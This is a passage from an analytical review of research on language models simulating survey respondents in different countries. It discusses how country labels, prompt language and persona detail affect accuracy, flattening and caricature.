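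The study covers one question and three countries, and part of its account is inconsistent. Czolgowski and Iyasele say Gemma answered 7 for almost every persona, but that would give China a score of at least 0.47. Their point about shape still holds, and it applies to any ranking of countries by how well a model represents them.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models serve some countries worse even when the prompt names the country and describes the person in detail. The researchers took 1,000 WVS respondents from each of 64 countries and wrote a short profile of each person from 46 facts, including their work, income, health, religion, trust and perceived freedom. Four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) then predicted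 how satisfied each person was with life, from 0 to 10.

For comparison, Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the real answers of 80 percent of the respondents and tested it on the rest. The regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma. Gemma, the least accurate model, had errors 31 percent larger than the regression's. The researchers compare the difference of 0.43 points to the effect of losing a job or marrying.

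The regression had a large advantage because it was fitted to about 51,000 real answers, while the models were given none. Since the researchers split the sample at random, the regression's training data also included people from the countries it was tested on. The result shows that a researcher who already has a survey should prefer a regression. The researchers could find out which method is better for a country without a survey by fitting the regression to 63 countries and testing it on the remaining one.

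The models also gave too little weight to a person's income and perceived freedom when predicting satisfaction, and most gave too much to education. They correctly predicted that unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, but overestimated how much.

The models' answers showed flattening, a fault in which simulated groups differ less than real ones. The researchers estimated how much more or less satisfied people in each country are than Americans with the same income, health, work and other characteristics. This country effect ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the real answers, but mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5 in the simulated ones, and between −0.2 and +0.2 for Llama. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the simulated effects for their countries were near or below zero. The simulated effects for Ethiopia, Iraq and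 Zimbabwe, which have the lowest real effects, put them only slightly below the United States.

### Why poorer countries fare worse

All four models captured the role of income, health and similar factors more accurately in countries with higher incomes, more internet users and a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Pataranutaporn and colleagues see this as a sign that training text is unequal across countries. GPT and Llama had their smallest total errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia, which fits this explanation. But Gemma did best on Iraq and worst on Mexico, which is richer than Iraq and has far more presence online.

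Another explanation is that people in some countries are harder to predict by any method. All the models and the regression made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. A country with many such people would show large errors even if its residents' writing were plentiful online. Comparing each model's error in Ethiopia with the regression's error there would help separate the two explanations.

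The results for income are harder to explain this way. In less developed countries, satisfaction rises steeply with income, because extra money matters more to people who have little. All four models predicted almost the same slope for rich and poor countries, too shallow for the poor ones and too steep for the rich ones, as if they had learned one average relationship and used it everywhere.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suspected that models rely on which ideas sound alike or often appear together. For instance, people often write about education as a route to a good life, although it has little direct link to satisfaction once income and health are taken into account. In their preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), they tested this suspicion with invented facts that the models could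 not have learned in training.

They had another model write fake research papers claiming, for example, that hearing unicorn voices every day makes people more satisfied and that having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. They put these papers in the prompt and added one odd detail to each person's profile. This was either one of the two details in the papers or one of five others with meanings between those two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. If the models had applied only what the papers claimed, the five new details would have made no difference.

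In GPT and Gemma, predicted satisfaction fell smoothly from the unicorn end to the dinosaur end. The slope was weaker and noisier in Llama, and too flat in Claude to distinguish from no effect. Swapping the claims in the papers reversed the slope, and fake papers about unrelated topics produced no slope.

The experiment shows that some models extend a claim to things that sound similar. This may not be a mistake, since a sensible person who believed the paper about unicorns might well expect fairies to help too. The experiment also doesn't show that this kind of generalization caused the errors about education or Ethiopia.

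### Corrections that spread to other countries

If missing information is the problem, supplying it should help. With the original prompt, Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with life as comparable Americans, or more satisfied. Pataranutaporn and colleagues added a sentence saying that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with life than people in most other parts of the world, and tested the new prompt on 14,000 people from these four countries and ten others.

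Claude's predictions for all four African countries fell below those for the United States, and its errors for those countries shrank substantially but didn't disappear. Predictions also changed for Latin America and for countries such as Japan and Germany, which the sentence didn't mention. The researchers tried the correction only on Claude, because it had generalized least from the fake papers, so the side effects could be larger in other models.

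The added sentence is a generalization about a whole region. It is true on average, but it gives a model no information about how Kenya differs from Ethiopia or which Kenyans are satisfied. The researchers also needed surveys from those countries to know it was true.

Czolgowski and Iyasele saw a similar side effect when they gave Bielik extra training on the most common answers of five groups of Americans to 236 questions unrelated to religion. On the question about God, the model's error fell by an average of 17 percent for those five groups. It also fell by 10 percent for Slovaks, whose religiosity is similar, but rose by 50 percent for the Chinese personas, because the training had pushed Bielik's answers upward for everyone. An overall average would have hidden this, since the gains for Slovaks partly offset the losses for the Chinese.

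### Better results outside the West

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) seems to contradict the view that models fail outside the West. It compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women in the workforce. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries. GPT-4 overstated how progressive and financially literate people were in all three, but less so in the Gulf states than in the United States. However, the correlations between simulated and real answers tended to be weaker for the Gulf states.

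The smaller bias and the weaker correlation can occur together because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose simulated Americans come out half a point too progressive on every question. The average bias is half a point, but the correlation across questions is perfect. Now suppose simulated Saudis come out one point too progressive on half the questions and one point too conservative on the other half. Their average bias is zero, although every answer is further off than it is for the Americans. A smaller average bias is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 represents Saudis better than Americans.

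In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated 1,482 respondents to a 2024 face-to-face national survey in Chile. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched the real person's answer in 94.0 percent of cases. The researchers call the performance on trust questions excellent.

The three models' scores on this question are identical to three decimal places, and they are exactly what a model would get by assigning everyone the majority answer. If 94 percent of Chileans give one answer and the model assigns it to all of them, its accuracy is 0.940. Precision, the share of the model's uses of an answer that are correct, is 0.94 for the majority answer and zero for the others. Weighting by the number of people who gave each answer makes the overall precision 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.883. The F1 score, which combines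 precision with the share of people who gave each answer that the model correctly identifies, is 0.911. All three results match the published figures. The two GPT models' scores for trust in Congress, where accuracy was 0.893, follow the same pattern.

The models have evidently learned that Chileans distrust their political parties, a fact about a country not usually counted as Western. That is enough to produce an accurate national total, but the scores don't show that the models can identify the few Chileans who trust a party. The models did much worse when opinion was more divided. On the state of the economy, 13 models matched the real person's answer in only 44 to 55 percent of cases.

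Chile is an unusual test of the idea that models default to Western views. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a comparison of seven models across 64 countries by Liu, Kaneko and Chu. The models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Yet Pataranutaporn and colleagues list Chile among the Latin American countries where models tend to underestimate life satisfaction. A model can therefore represent the same country well on one topic and badly on another.

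Much of the disagreement between these studies could come from their choice of questions and measures. To find out, researchers could have the same models answer the same questions as people from countries such as Chile, Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia and the United States, and report bias, correlation and individual accuracy separately. They could also compare each score with the score a model would get by always giving the country's most common answer. If Ethiopia's disadvantage disappeared after that comparison, the likely cause would be how Ethiopians' answers are spread across the options. If it remained, missing or misleading training text would be a better explanation.

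## What naming a country in the prompt changes

Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o which country its persona lived in, and for most countries its answers moved closer to those of the country named. Their prompts included no other personal details and they scored only national averages, so their results can't show how much a country label adds to a fuller description, or whether it also brings answers closer to those of individual people. Wang (2026) tested both in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*.

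### An experiment in 30 countries

Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, and 42 of the survey's questions on topics such as trust, happiness, immigration, religion and health. A program turned up to 20 facts about each respondent into a short description, which began with lines like "I live in Germany. I am female. I am 52 years old." Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered every question as that person, with a single number. All prompts were in English. Most results below are for Qwen, which did better, with Llama as a check.

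The first of Wang's two main measures compares countries. For each question, Wang averaged the real answers and the simulated answers in each country, then calculated the correlation between the 30 pairs of averages. The second measure compares people within a country, for example by checking whether the model simulates higher trust in the police for Germans who report more trust than other Germans. A model can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second if it gives each person an answer close to their country's average, plus some random variation.

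Wang calculated the first measure separately for each question because combining the questions is misleading. For Qwen, the correlation across all countries and questions is 0.82, but the median for individual questions is 0.44. The combined correlation is higher partly because some questions use a scale from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, and both the simulated and real averages tend to be higher on longer scales.

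### What the name adds

Wang varied the facts in the description and kept the respondents and questions the same.

| Facts in the description | Median correlation of country averages (Qwen) |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts except country and region | 0.34 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |

When Wang added the country to age and gender, the correlation rose from zero to 0.52, and the country alone did just as well. No other group of facts consistently raised the correlation. Political views and socioeconomic facts lowered it when added to age, gender and country, and household income accounted for nearly all of the socioeconomic effect.

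The description without a country still reached 0.34 because the other facts in it partly reveal the country. A simple classifier given only that text identified the right country 29 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing. It relied mostly on the wording of education, marital status and work categories.

Wang also named a wrong country in every respondent's description and left the rest unchanged. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' own country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. Giving a wrong name seems worse than giving no name, though the margin of error for this difference almost includes zero.

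When a person's description named a country other than their own, the model's answers matched the named country hardly any better than they matched the person's original one. The rest of the description must therefore still have influenced the answers.

None of this helped the models predict individuals' answers. The median correlation within countries was at most 0.028 for every model Wang used, whether the prompt told the model to be the person or to predict the person's answer. A regression using age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.210. Wang fitted it to the real answers, which the models never saw, so it shows how much these five facts could explain rather than how well a model should be expected to do. Even a correlation of 0.210 means that the five facts account for only about 4 percent of the differences between people in the same country, and the models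 captured less than 0.1 percent. When Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95 percent of the variation between simulated people within a country was random.

The countries with the most accurate simulated averages also aren't necessarily those with the most accurate individual predictions. Across the 42 questions, the correlation between simulated and actual national averages was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. For individuals, the average correlation was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel, the highest of the 30 countries.

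### Rankings that came out backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries roughly in reverse. The correlation was −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and −0.73 for whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt. The countries most accepting of gay people came out as the least accepting. A researcher who saw only these results might conclude that the model is prejudiced or reproduces badly wrong stereotypes of those countries.

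The reversed rankings came mainly from the answer format. In the survey, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", but the prompt gave only "Scale: 1-5". Qwen apparently treated higher numbers as stronger agreement. If it associates Sweden with acceptance of gay people, it gives simulated Swedes a 5, which means strong disagreement in the survey. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings were on the 13 questions whose scales run against the direction of the question.

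When this error occurs, correct associations make the results worse. Adding the country to the full description improved the ranking on 27 of the 29 ordinary questions, but on only one of the 13 reversed ones.

Wang tested this explanation by naming the two ends of the scale in words for 22 questions. The country label then helped on every question with an ordinary scale and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main comparison. With the full description, Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Llama's results changed in the same way. On a stricter selection of eight reversed questions, the difference between the two kinds of question shrank but did not disappear, so the format may not fully explain it.

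An earlier version of the experiment provides more direct evidence, because its descriptions included some of the facts that the questions asked about, such as the person's health. Qwen's answers about health still had a correlation of −0.33 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 for the number of people the respondent could discuss personal matters with, where a higher number means more people. Qwen could copy a fact from the description, but it put the fact at the wrong end of the scale when a higher number meant worse health. Wang removed these facts from the final version.

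Real respondents rarely face this problem, because the interviewer shows them a card with labels. Naming the ends of the scale also raised the median correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079 on the same 22 questions. The format therefore caused part of the failure with individuals too, but most of that failure remained. Wang suggests that some published studies may disagree because they present the scale differently, not because their models have learned different things about countries.

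### Averaging the neighbours

A correlation of 0.52 is useful only if a researcher has no better way to estimate the answers. Wang therefore tested a method that uses no language model and estimates a country's average answer from the averages of the other countries in its region. Its median error was 0.056 of the length of the scale, against 0.180 for Qwen with the full description. On a question with answers from 0 to 10, that is about half a point against 1.8 points. The regional method was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions, including nearly all those with ordinary scales, so the format error can't explain its advantage.

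The neighbours' advantage was much smaller for ranking countries, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.52 for Qwen when it was given only the country's name. Two identical runs of Qwen can differ by more than this gap. Qwen put the countries in roughly the right order, but its averages were too high in all 30, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria, and its differences between countries were much too small. Adding national income per person to the regional method raised its correlation to 0.62 and lowered its error slightly.

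Much stronger models may do better against such a baseline. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including the European Social Survey. It expresses accuracy as the number of randomly chosen real people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. Another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10 people. The five open models were equivalent to 6 to 8 people, GPT-6 Astra to 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 to 23.

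So the best current models do better than using the answer from one other population. Wang's baseline averages several nearby countries, so it is probably harder to beat, and Bang and colleagues did not test it. By their figures, the best result is also modest. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points.

The regional average requires surveys that asked the same question in neighbouring countries, and it will be wrong for a country that differs sharply from its region. Wang sees a possible use for simulated respondents in exploratory rankings where no comparable survey exists, but only on topics where the model has done well in earlier tests. Wang recommends against using the model to extend surveys in Europe, where surveys from neighbouring countries are plentiful.

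### One assumption per country

Wang concludes that the country label works as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that further details about the person do not revise. This fits the large gain from naming the country and the lack of gain from adding other details. It fits the experiment with wrong country names less well, because the other details clearly pulled the answers away from the country in the prompt. A more cautious conclusion is that the label supplies most of the useful information about differences between countries, and that the other details change these small models' answers without improving them.

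Relying on the country might be sensible, since a careful human forecaster who knew only a stranger's age, gender and country would probably also give the country the most weight when guessing their trust in parliament. Wang replies that a forecaster who weighed the evidence properly would not become less accurate after learning more relevant facts, yet Qwen's country rankings got worse when the description included income.

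That reply is weaker than it looks. The descriptions placed each person's income in a tenth of the national distribution ("My household income is in the 6th decile"), which shows where the person stands within a country but little about how countries differ. This information could therefore distort a model's estimates of national averages and still be reasonably useful for predicting individuals. The results for individuals are better evidence that the models didn't use the descriptions sensibly, because income, education and politics do predict some of the differences between people, and the models missed almost all of them.

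It is hard to tell whether a model's associations with a country come from survey results or from stereotypes, because the two often agree. If a model gives simulated Swedes high trust in the police, it may have learned this from published surveys, from news reports or from a general belief that Scandinavians are trusting. Wang says the experiment cannot separate these sources. Terracciano and colleagues had already found that people agree about national character even where personality measurements do not support their views.

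Wang found that Qwen did best on topics with a large public literature, such as trust in institutions and life satisfaction, and ranked countries backwards on health, income and safety. This pattern may mean that the model reproduces what people say about a country rather than what its residents say about themselves, but the format error already explains the backwards rankings, because the questions on those three topics were among those with reversed scales.

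Results from larger models also count against this reading. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for 12 countries besides the United States. Naming the country helped most on religion, but the models still had difficulty predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much people in India trust institutions and did not reproduce the unusually high trust that people in China report. Ranking European countries on trust may be easier than placing China and India, or the difference may come from the measures, since Wedgwood and colleagues scored distance rather than rank.

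Recent polls can rule out one form of survey knowledge, the recall of published results. On 21 questions from the American General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the answers, so they added 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models had finished training. On these, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents and ranked in almost the same order. The strongest models can evidently do more than recall old surveys, at least for the United States and Western Europe, where most of the new polls came from. But a model that relied on accurate stereotypes would also do well on the new polls.

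A sharper test would use questions on which a country's reputation and its survey answers disagree. Japan looks like such a case in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which examined advice on personal dilemmas such as arranged marriage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users from Japan advice that was 0.43 points more group-oriented, on a five-point scale, than Japanese answers to the World Values Survey suggest. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

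The paper lists question 75 as its measure of attitudes to gender roles and question 71 as its measure of attitudes to authority. In that round of the survey, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 71 is about confidence in the government. Unless the numbers are misprints, the study compared the advice with answers about something else, so it can't show that the models stereotype Japan.

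### Newer models and richer descriptions

Wang's two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and are far weaker than current leading systems. Size can greatly affect the values a model expresses. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that these values differed more between small and large versions of Llama 2 than between Llama 2 and another model family.

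Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, detailed profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. For each step up a ten-step income scale, satisfaction rose by 0.22 points in the real answers and by 0.24 to 0.28 points in the simulated ones.

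Powdthavee then took 2,000 of these people and gave each of them all ten income positions in turn, leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. Claude's predictions rose by 0.15 points per step, or about 1.4 points from bottom to top. Each person's country stayed the same, so a single assumption per country can't explain Claude's predictions.

Powdthavee's results may differ from Wang's for several reasons besides the size and age of the models. Powdthavee's profiles included attitudes such as trust and sense of control over life, which Wang mostly left out. Life satisfaction was also one of the two questions on which Qwen predicted individuals' answers best, with a correlation of about 0.14. And a model can respond strongly to income without predicting individuals' answers well.

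Newer models can also partly predict how groups within a country differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a group, such as an age band, had answered. On 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, the models scored 79 to 83 percent for getting the direction right, with half credit when they left the national figure unchanged. A statistical model based on each group's usual departure from the national figure scored 77 percent. Imam's company sells a simulation product, but these results are for its competitors' models. The results suggest that a strong model can use details about people when the prompt already supplies the correct national figure.

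Predicting individuals remains much harder. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four models, including a version of Claude Sonnet, beat a simple lookup based on demographic facts. On World Values Survey questions, they scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below it. However, the lookup had the advantage of using real answers, as did the regression that beat the models in the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues.

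These results suggest that Wang's account fits small models given sparse descriptions better than current leading ones. No one has yet repeated the full experiment, with missing and wrong country names, on a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

### The language of the prompt

A researcher can also signal a country by writing the prompt in its language. This seems more natural than a label, since most real interviews in Poland are in Polish. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin, 2024) compared the two cues using GPT-3.5 and an earlier experiment with 7,286 people in 14 European countries and Israel.

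The participants had read a news article that predicted economic decline and, in some versions, blamed politicians, immigrants or both. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with it and how willing they were to act on it. Kwok and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same article and a description of each participant, and fitted the same regression to the real and the simulated ratings. The regression estimates whether people in each country were more or less persuaded, and more or less ready to act, than average. The researchers counted how often the real and simulated estimates were in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

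When the prompts were in English and named no country, the estimates agreed 51 percent of the time. Naming the country raised this to 70 percent. When the prompts named the country but were written in each simulated participant's native language, agreement was no longer reliably better than chance.

Two control experiments help explain this failure. When Kwok and colleagues assigned the languages to countries at random, so that all the simulated Swedes might get Greek prompts, the results were about as bad as with native languages. When they assigned a language at random to each participant, the results were about as good as with English alone. Each language evidently shifts GPT-3.5's ratings in its own way. If everyone in a country gets the same language, that shift looks like a national difference but doesn't match the real one. If each country gets a mix of languages, the shifts average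 out.

The 70 percent figure measures only whether the simulated differences went in the right direction, and their sizes were often far off. Real Swedes were 0.78 points less persuaded than average, compared with 0.04 points for simulated Swedes. GPT-3.5 is also an old model.

Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They first asked each model questions in English without naming a country, and measured how far its answers were from those of real people in a given country. They then switched to the local language and tried three ways of mentioning the country: as the user's home, as the home of a persona, and in a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The initial distance was 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each change reduced it. Negative numbers mean the distance grew.

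| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt's language helped one model slightly and made the other three worse. Naming a persona's country helped all four, and asking for a prediction helped three of them more. But Wang found that the much smaller Qwen had the same median correlation of country averages, 0.44, whether the prompt used a persona or asked for a prediction.

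Naming the country removed at most about a fifth of the distance between a model's answers and those of the country's people. Each model gave only one answer per question, so where people in a country disagree, even the best possible answer would leave some distance. The gains were large for countries such as Jordan and very small for Britain, Canada and the United States. A model's broad idea of a country seems to help most when people there answer very differently from the model's default.

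Using the user's language instead of English can also shift different models' advice in opposite directions. Jeripity Venkata compared advice in English with advice in the user's language, naming the country in both cases. This comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful survey questions. On the five-point scale, the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

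Asking a model in English to answer as a native speaker of another language is not a substitute for a conversation in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an online forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. The models answered in two ways for each of 12 languages. For Korean, for example, each model received and answered the questions in Korean, and also answered them in English as "a native Korean speaker". The researchers compared English translations of the Korean answers with the answers written in English.

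One question concerned a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as the Korean persona, it told him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

Across all the questions, answers written with a persona used more words associated with warmth and friendliness but gave less practical help with planning what to do. When the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, they chose confrontation in 32.3 percent of cases with a persona and 28.8 percent when answering in the other language. They chose it in 34.1 percent of cases when given the original English questions without a persona, so the persona answers were closer to the models' ordinary English advice.

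The main differences persisted when Won and Hu reworded the persona, kept only the best translations, or used a second model to judge the answers. But they had no answers from real speakers of Korean or the other languages, so the study can't show which method comes closer to what those people would say.

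## Too little difference and too much: flattening and caricature

Simulated people can differ too little or too much. Flattening between countries means that simulated Kenyans and Germans, for example, give more similar answers than real Kenyans and Germans do. Caricature means that their answers differ more than those of the real people. Both errors also occur between groups within a country, such as the young and the old. Flattening can also occur within a single group, when all its simulated members give the group's typical answer.

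The same simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and flatten the differences within them. Suppose 60 percent of young people and 40 percent of old people in a country support a new law, and the two groups are the same size, but a simulation puts the figures at 95 and 5 percent. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 90, and the people within each group have become much more alike. National support is still 50 percent and the overall variance of the answers is unchanged, so a researcher who checks only the national figures will miss both errors.

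### Caricature in open-ended answers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the idea of testing simulations for caricature. It borrowed its definition from earlier writing on drawn caricatures, in which a caricature makes its subject easy to recognise by exaggerating features the subject really has, so a portrait that gets everything wrong is not a caricature.

The researchers had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 personas: a plain "person" and 14 others with a stated race or ethnicity, gender, age or political leaning. They collected 100 comments for each persona and topic, then compared these with comments by "a person" on the same topic and with comments by the same persona when no topic was given.

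The test has two steps. First, a classifier tries to tell the persona's comments from those of "a person" on the same topic. If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature. The second step measures how far the comments have moved from the topic toward the persona:

exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

Here *s* is the average similarity of the comments to an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and *t* and *p* are the same average for the two reference sets. The score is 0 when the comments resemble anybody's comments on the topic, and 1 when they resemble what the persona writes without a topic. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about the topic when simulating a "person" but about identity when simulating a nonbinary person.

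The classifier identified every persona better than chance. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. Exaggeration was higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones, and it fell steadily as the researchers made a health topic more precise. Cheng and colleagues did not test nationalities, but if the same holds for them, a vague question to a simulated Kenyan is likely to produce more caricature than a precise one.

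The study included no comments by real people. Its score measures distance from the model's own default, so it can't show whether real Hispanic forum users mention their background less often than GPT-4's simulated ones did. The score also misses stereotypes that fit the topic. For example, GPT-4's simulated women praised a new vacuum cleaner and still had low scores.

### Answers that resemble an outsider's imitation

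Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 participants to compare models with people across 16 American identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members of the group and imitations by people outside it. They then had four models, including GPT-4, answer the same questions in free text from the perspective of each group, and used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'.

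One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per group, and the figure fell to 15 for White people but was still 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for nonbinary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". The effect disappeared on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

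Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People writing online rarely say which group they belong to, so a phrase such as "a blind person" mostly appears in writing about blind people, much of it by people who can see. White people seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, which leaves others to mention it. An experiment with names supports this account. When the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of real group members, probably because names often appear next to text their owners wrote. Names typical of White people helped less.

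The same mechanism could affect country labels. Kenyans writing for other Kenyans have little reason to mention their nationality, while foreigners writing about Kenya mention it often. But this is a guess, since the participants were all in the United States. Testing it would require comparing answers from Kenyans with answers from, for example, Germans imitating Kenyans.

All four models also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than people's on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Turning up the randomness of GPT-4's output didn't solve this, because its text became incoherent before it was as varied as the human answers.

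Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely output, and they expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. This part of their argument is weak because training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text. If 30 percent of writers hold a minority view, the best possible predictor gives that view a 30 percent probability. Flattening must therefore have some other cause, such as later training that favours one kind of answer.

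Newer models don't all flatten, either. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how strongly 340 Americans agreed, on a five-point scale, that vaccines are safe. They divided the variance of the predictions by the variance of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the answers did. The ratio was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude predicted that 34 percent of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4 percent did.

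Gemini's good score is misleading because the model predicted the same answer for 63 percent of people and the neutral answer for only 1 percent, while 26 percent of the real respondents had chosen the neutral answer. An ordinary statistical model using the same facts about each person scored 0.71. Any method that assigns each person their most likely answer tends to lose variety, so some of the flattening in such tests does not come from using language models.

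### A score for the distance between countries

Chae and colleagues devised a measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, for the same two errors between countries. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, counting every country equally, to get a centre. They then measure how far each country lies from that centre, using JSD, and average the result over all countries and questions:

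cultural divergence = average JSD between each country and the centre

preservation score = simulated cultural divergence / human cultural divergence

A score of 100 percent means that simulated countries lie as far apart as real ones. Lower scores indicate flattening and higher ones caricature.

The scores are easy to misread. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another answer yes to a question. The centre is 60 percent, and the two countries' divergences from it average 0.0076. If a simulation gives 80 and 40 percent instead, the centre is still 60 percent, but the average divergence rises to 0.0320. The score is therefore about 419 percent, although the gap has only doubled, from 20 points to 40.

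The score rises roughly with the square of the gap. In a controlled test, Chae and colleagues took real survey answers and increased every country's distance from the centre by half. The score rose to 254 percent for the World Values Survey and 231 percent for a personality questionnaire, roughly in line with the 225 percent expected from squaring 1.5. The square root of a score therefore gives a rough idea of how much too large or too small the gaps are. This rule of thumb comes from the arithmetic, and the paper doesn't propose it.

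### Country labels and detailed personas

Chae and colleagues applied the measure to Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and Llama-2-13B, and compared three kinds of prompt. The models answered six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a 50-item personality questionnaire for three. The last column of the table applies the square-root rule.

| Prompt | Preservation score | Implied size of gaps (real = 1) |
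|---|---|---|
| Country label only | 184–501% | 1.4–2.2 |
| One-line persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Detailed template | 14–59% | 0.4–0.8 |

So the highest score, 501 percent, would mean gaps a little over twice their real size. Kenya's divergence from the six-country centre was 0.027 in the real survey. Qwen3.5-27B overstated it at 0.171 when given only a country label, and understated it at 0.005 with the detailed template.

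Of the three templates, the detailed one gave the answers closest to the real ones, as measured by JSD, in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire. It did so despite erasing most national differences, because those differences are small compared with the models' other errors. Giving every country the average answers of all six countries would produce a JSD of only 0.022 from the real World Values Survey answers, while the median for the models' simulations was 0.235. A researcher who picks the prompt with the smallest error may therefore pick one that produces nearly the same answers for Kenyans and Germans.

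The lack of difference may come more from the personas than from the models. The template drew religion, income, personality and habits from the same lists for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was about as likely to be made religious as a simulated German. Drawing these traits in each country's real proportions might restore some of the difference.

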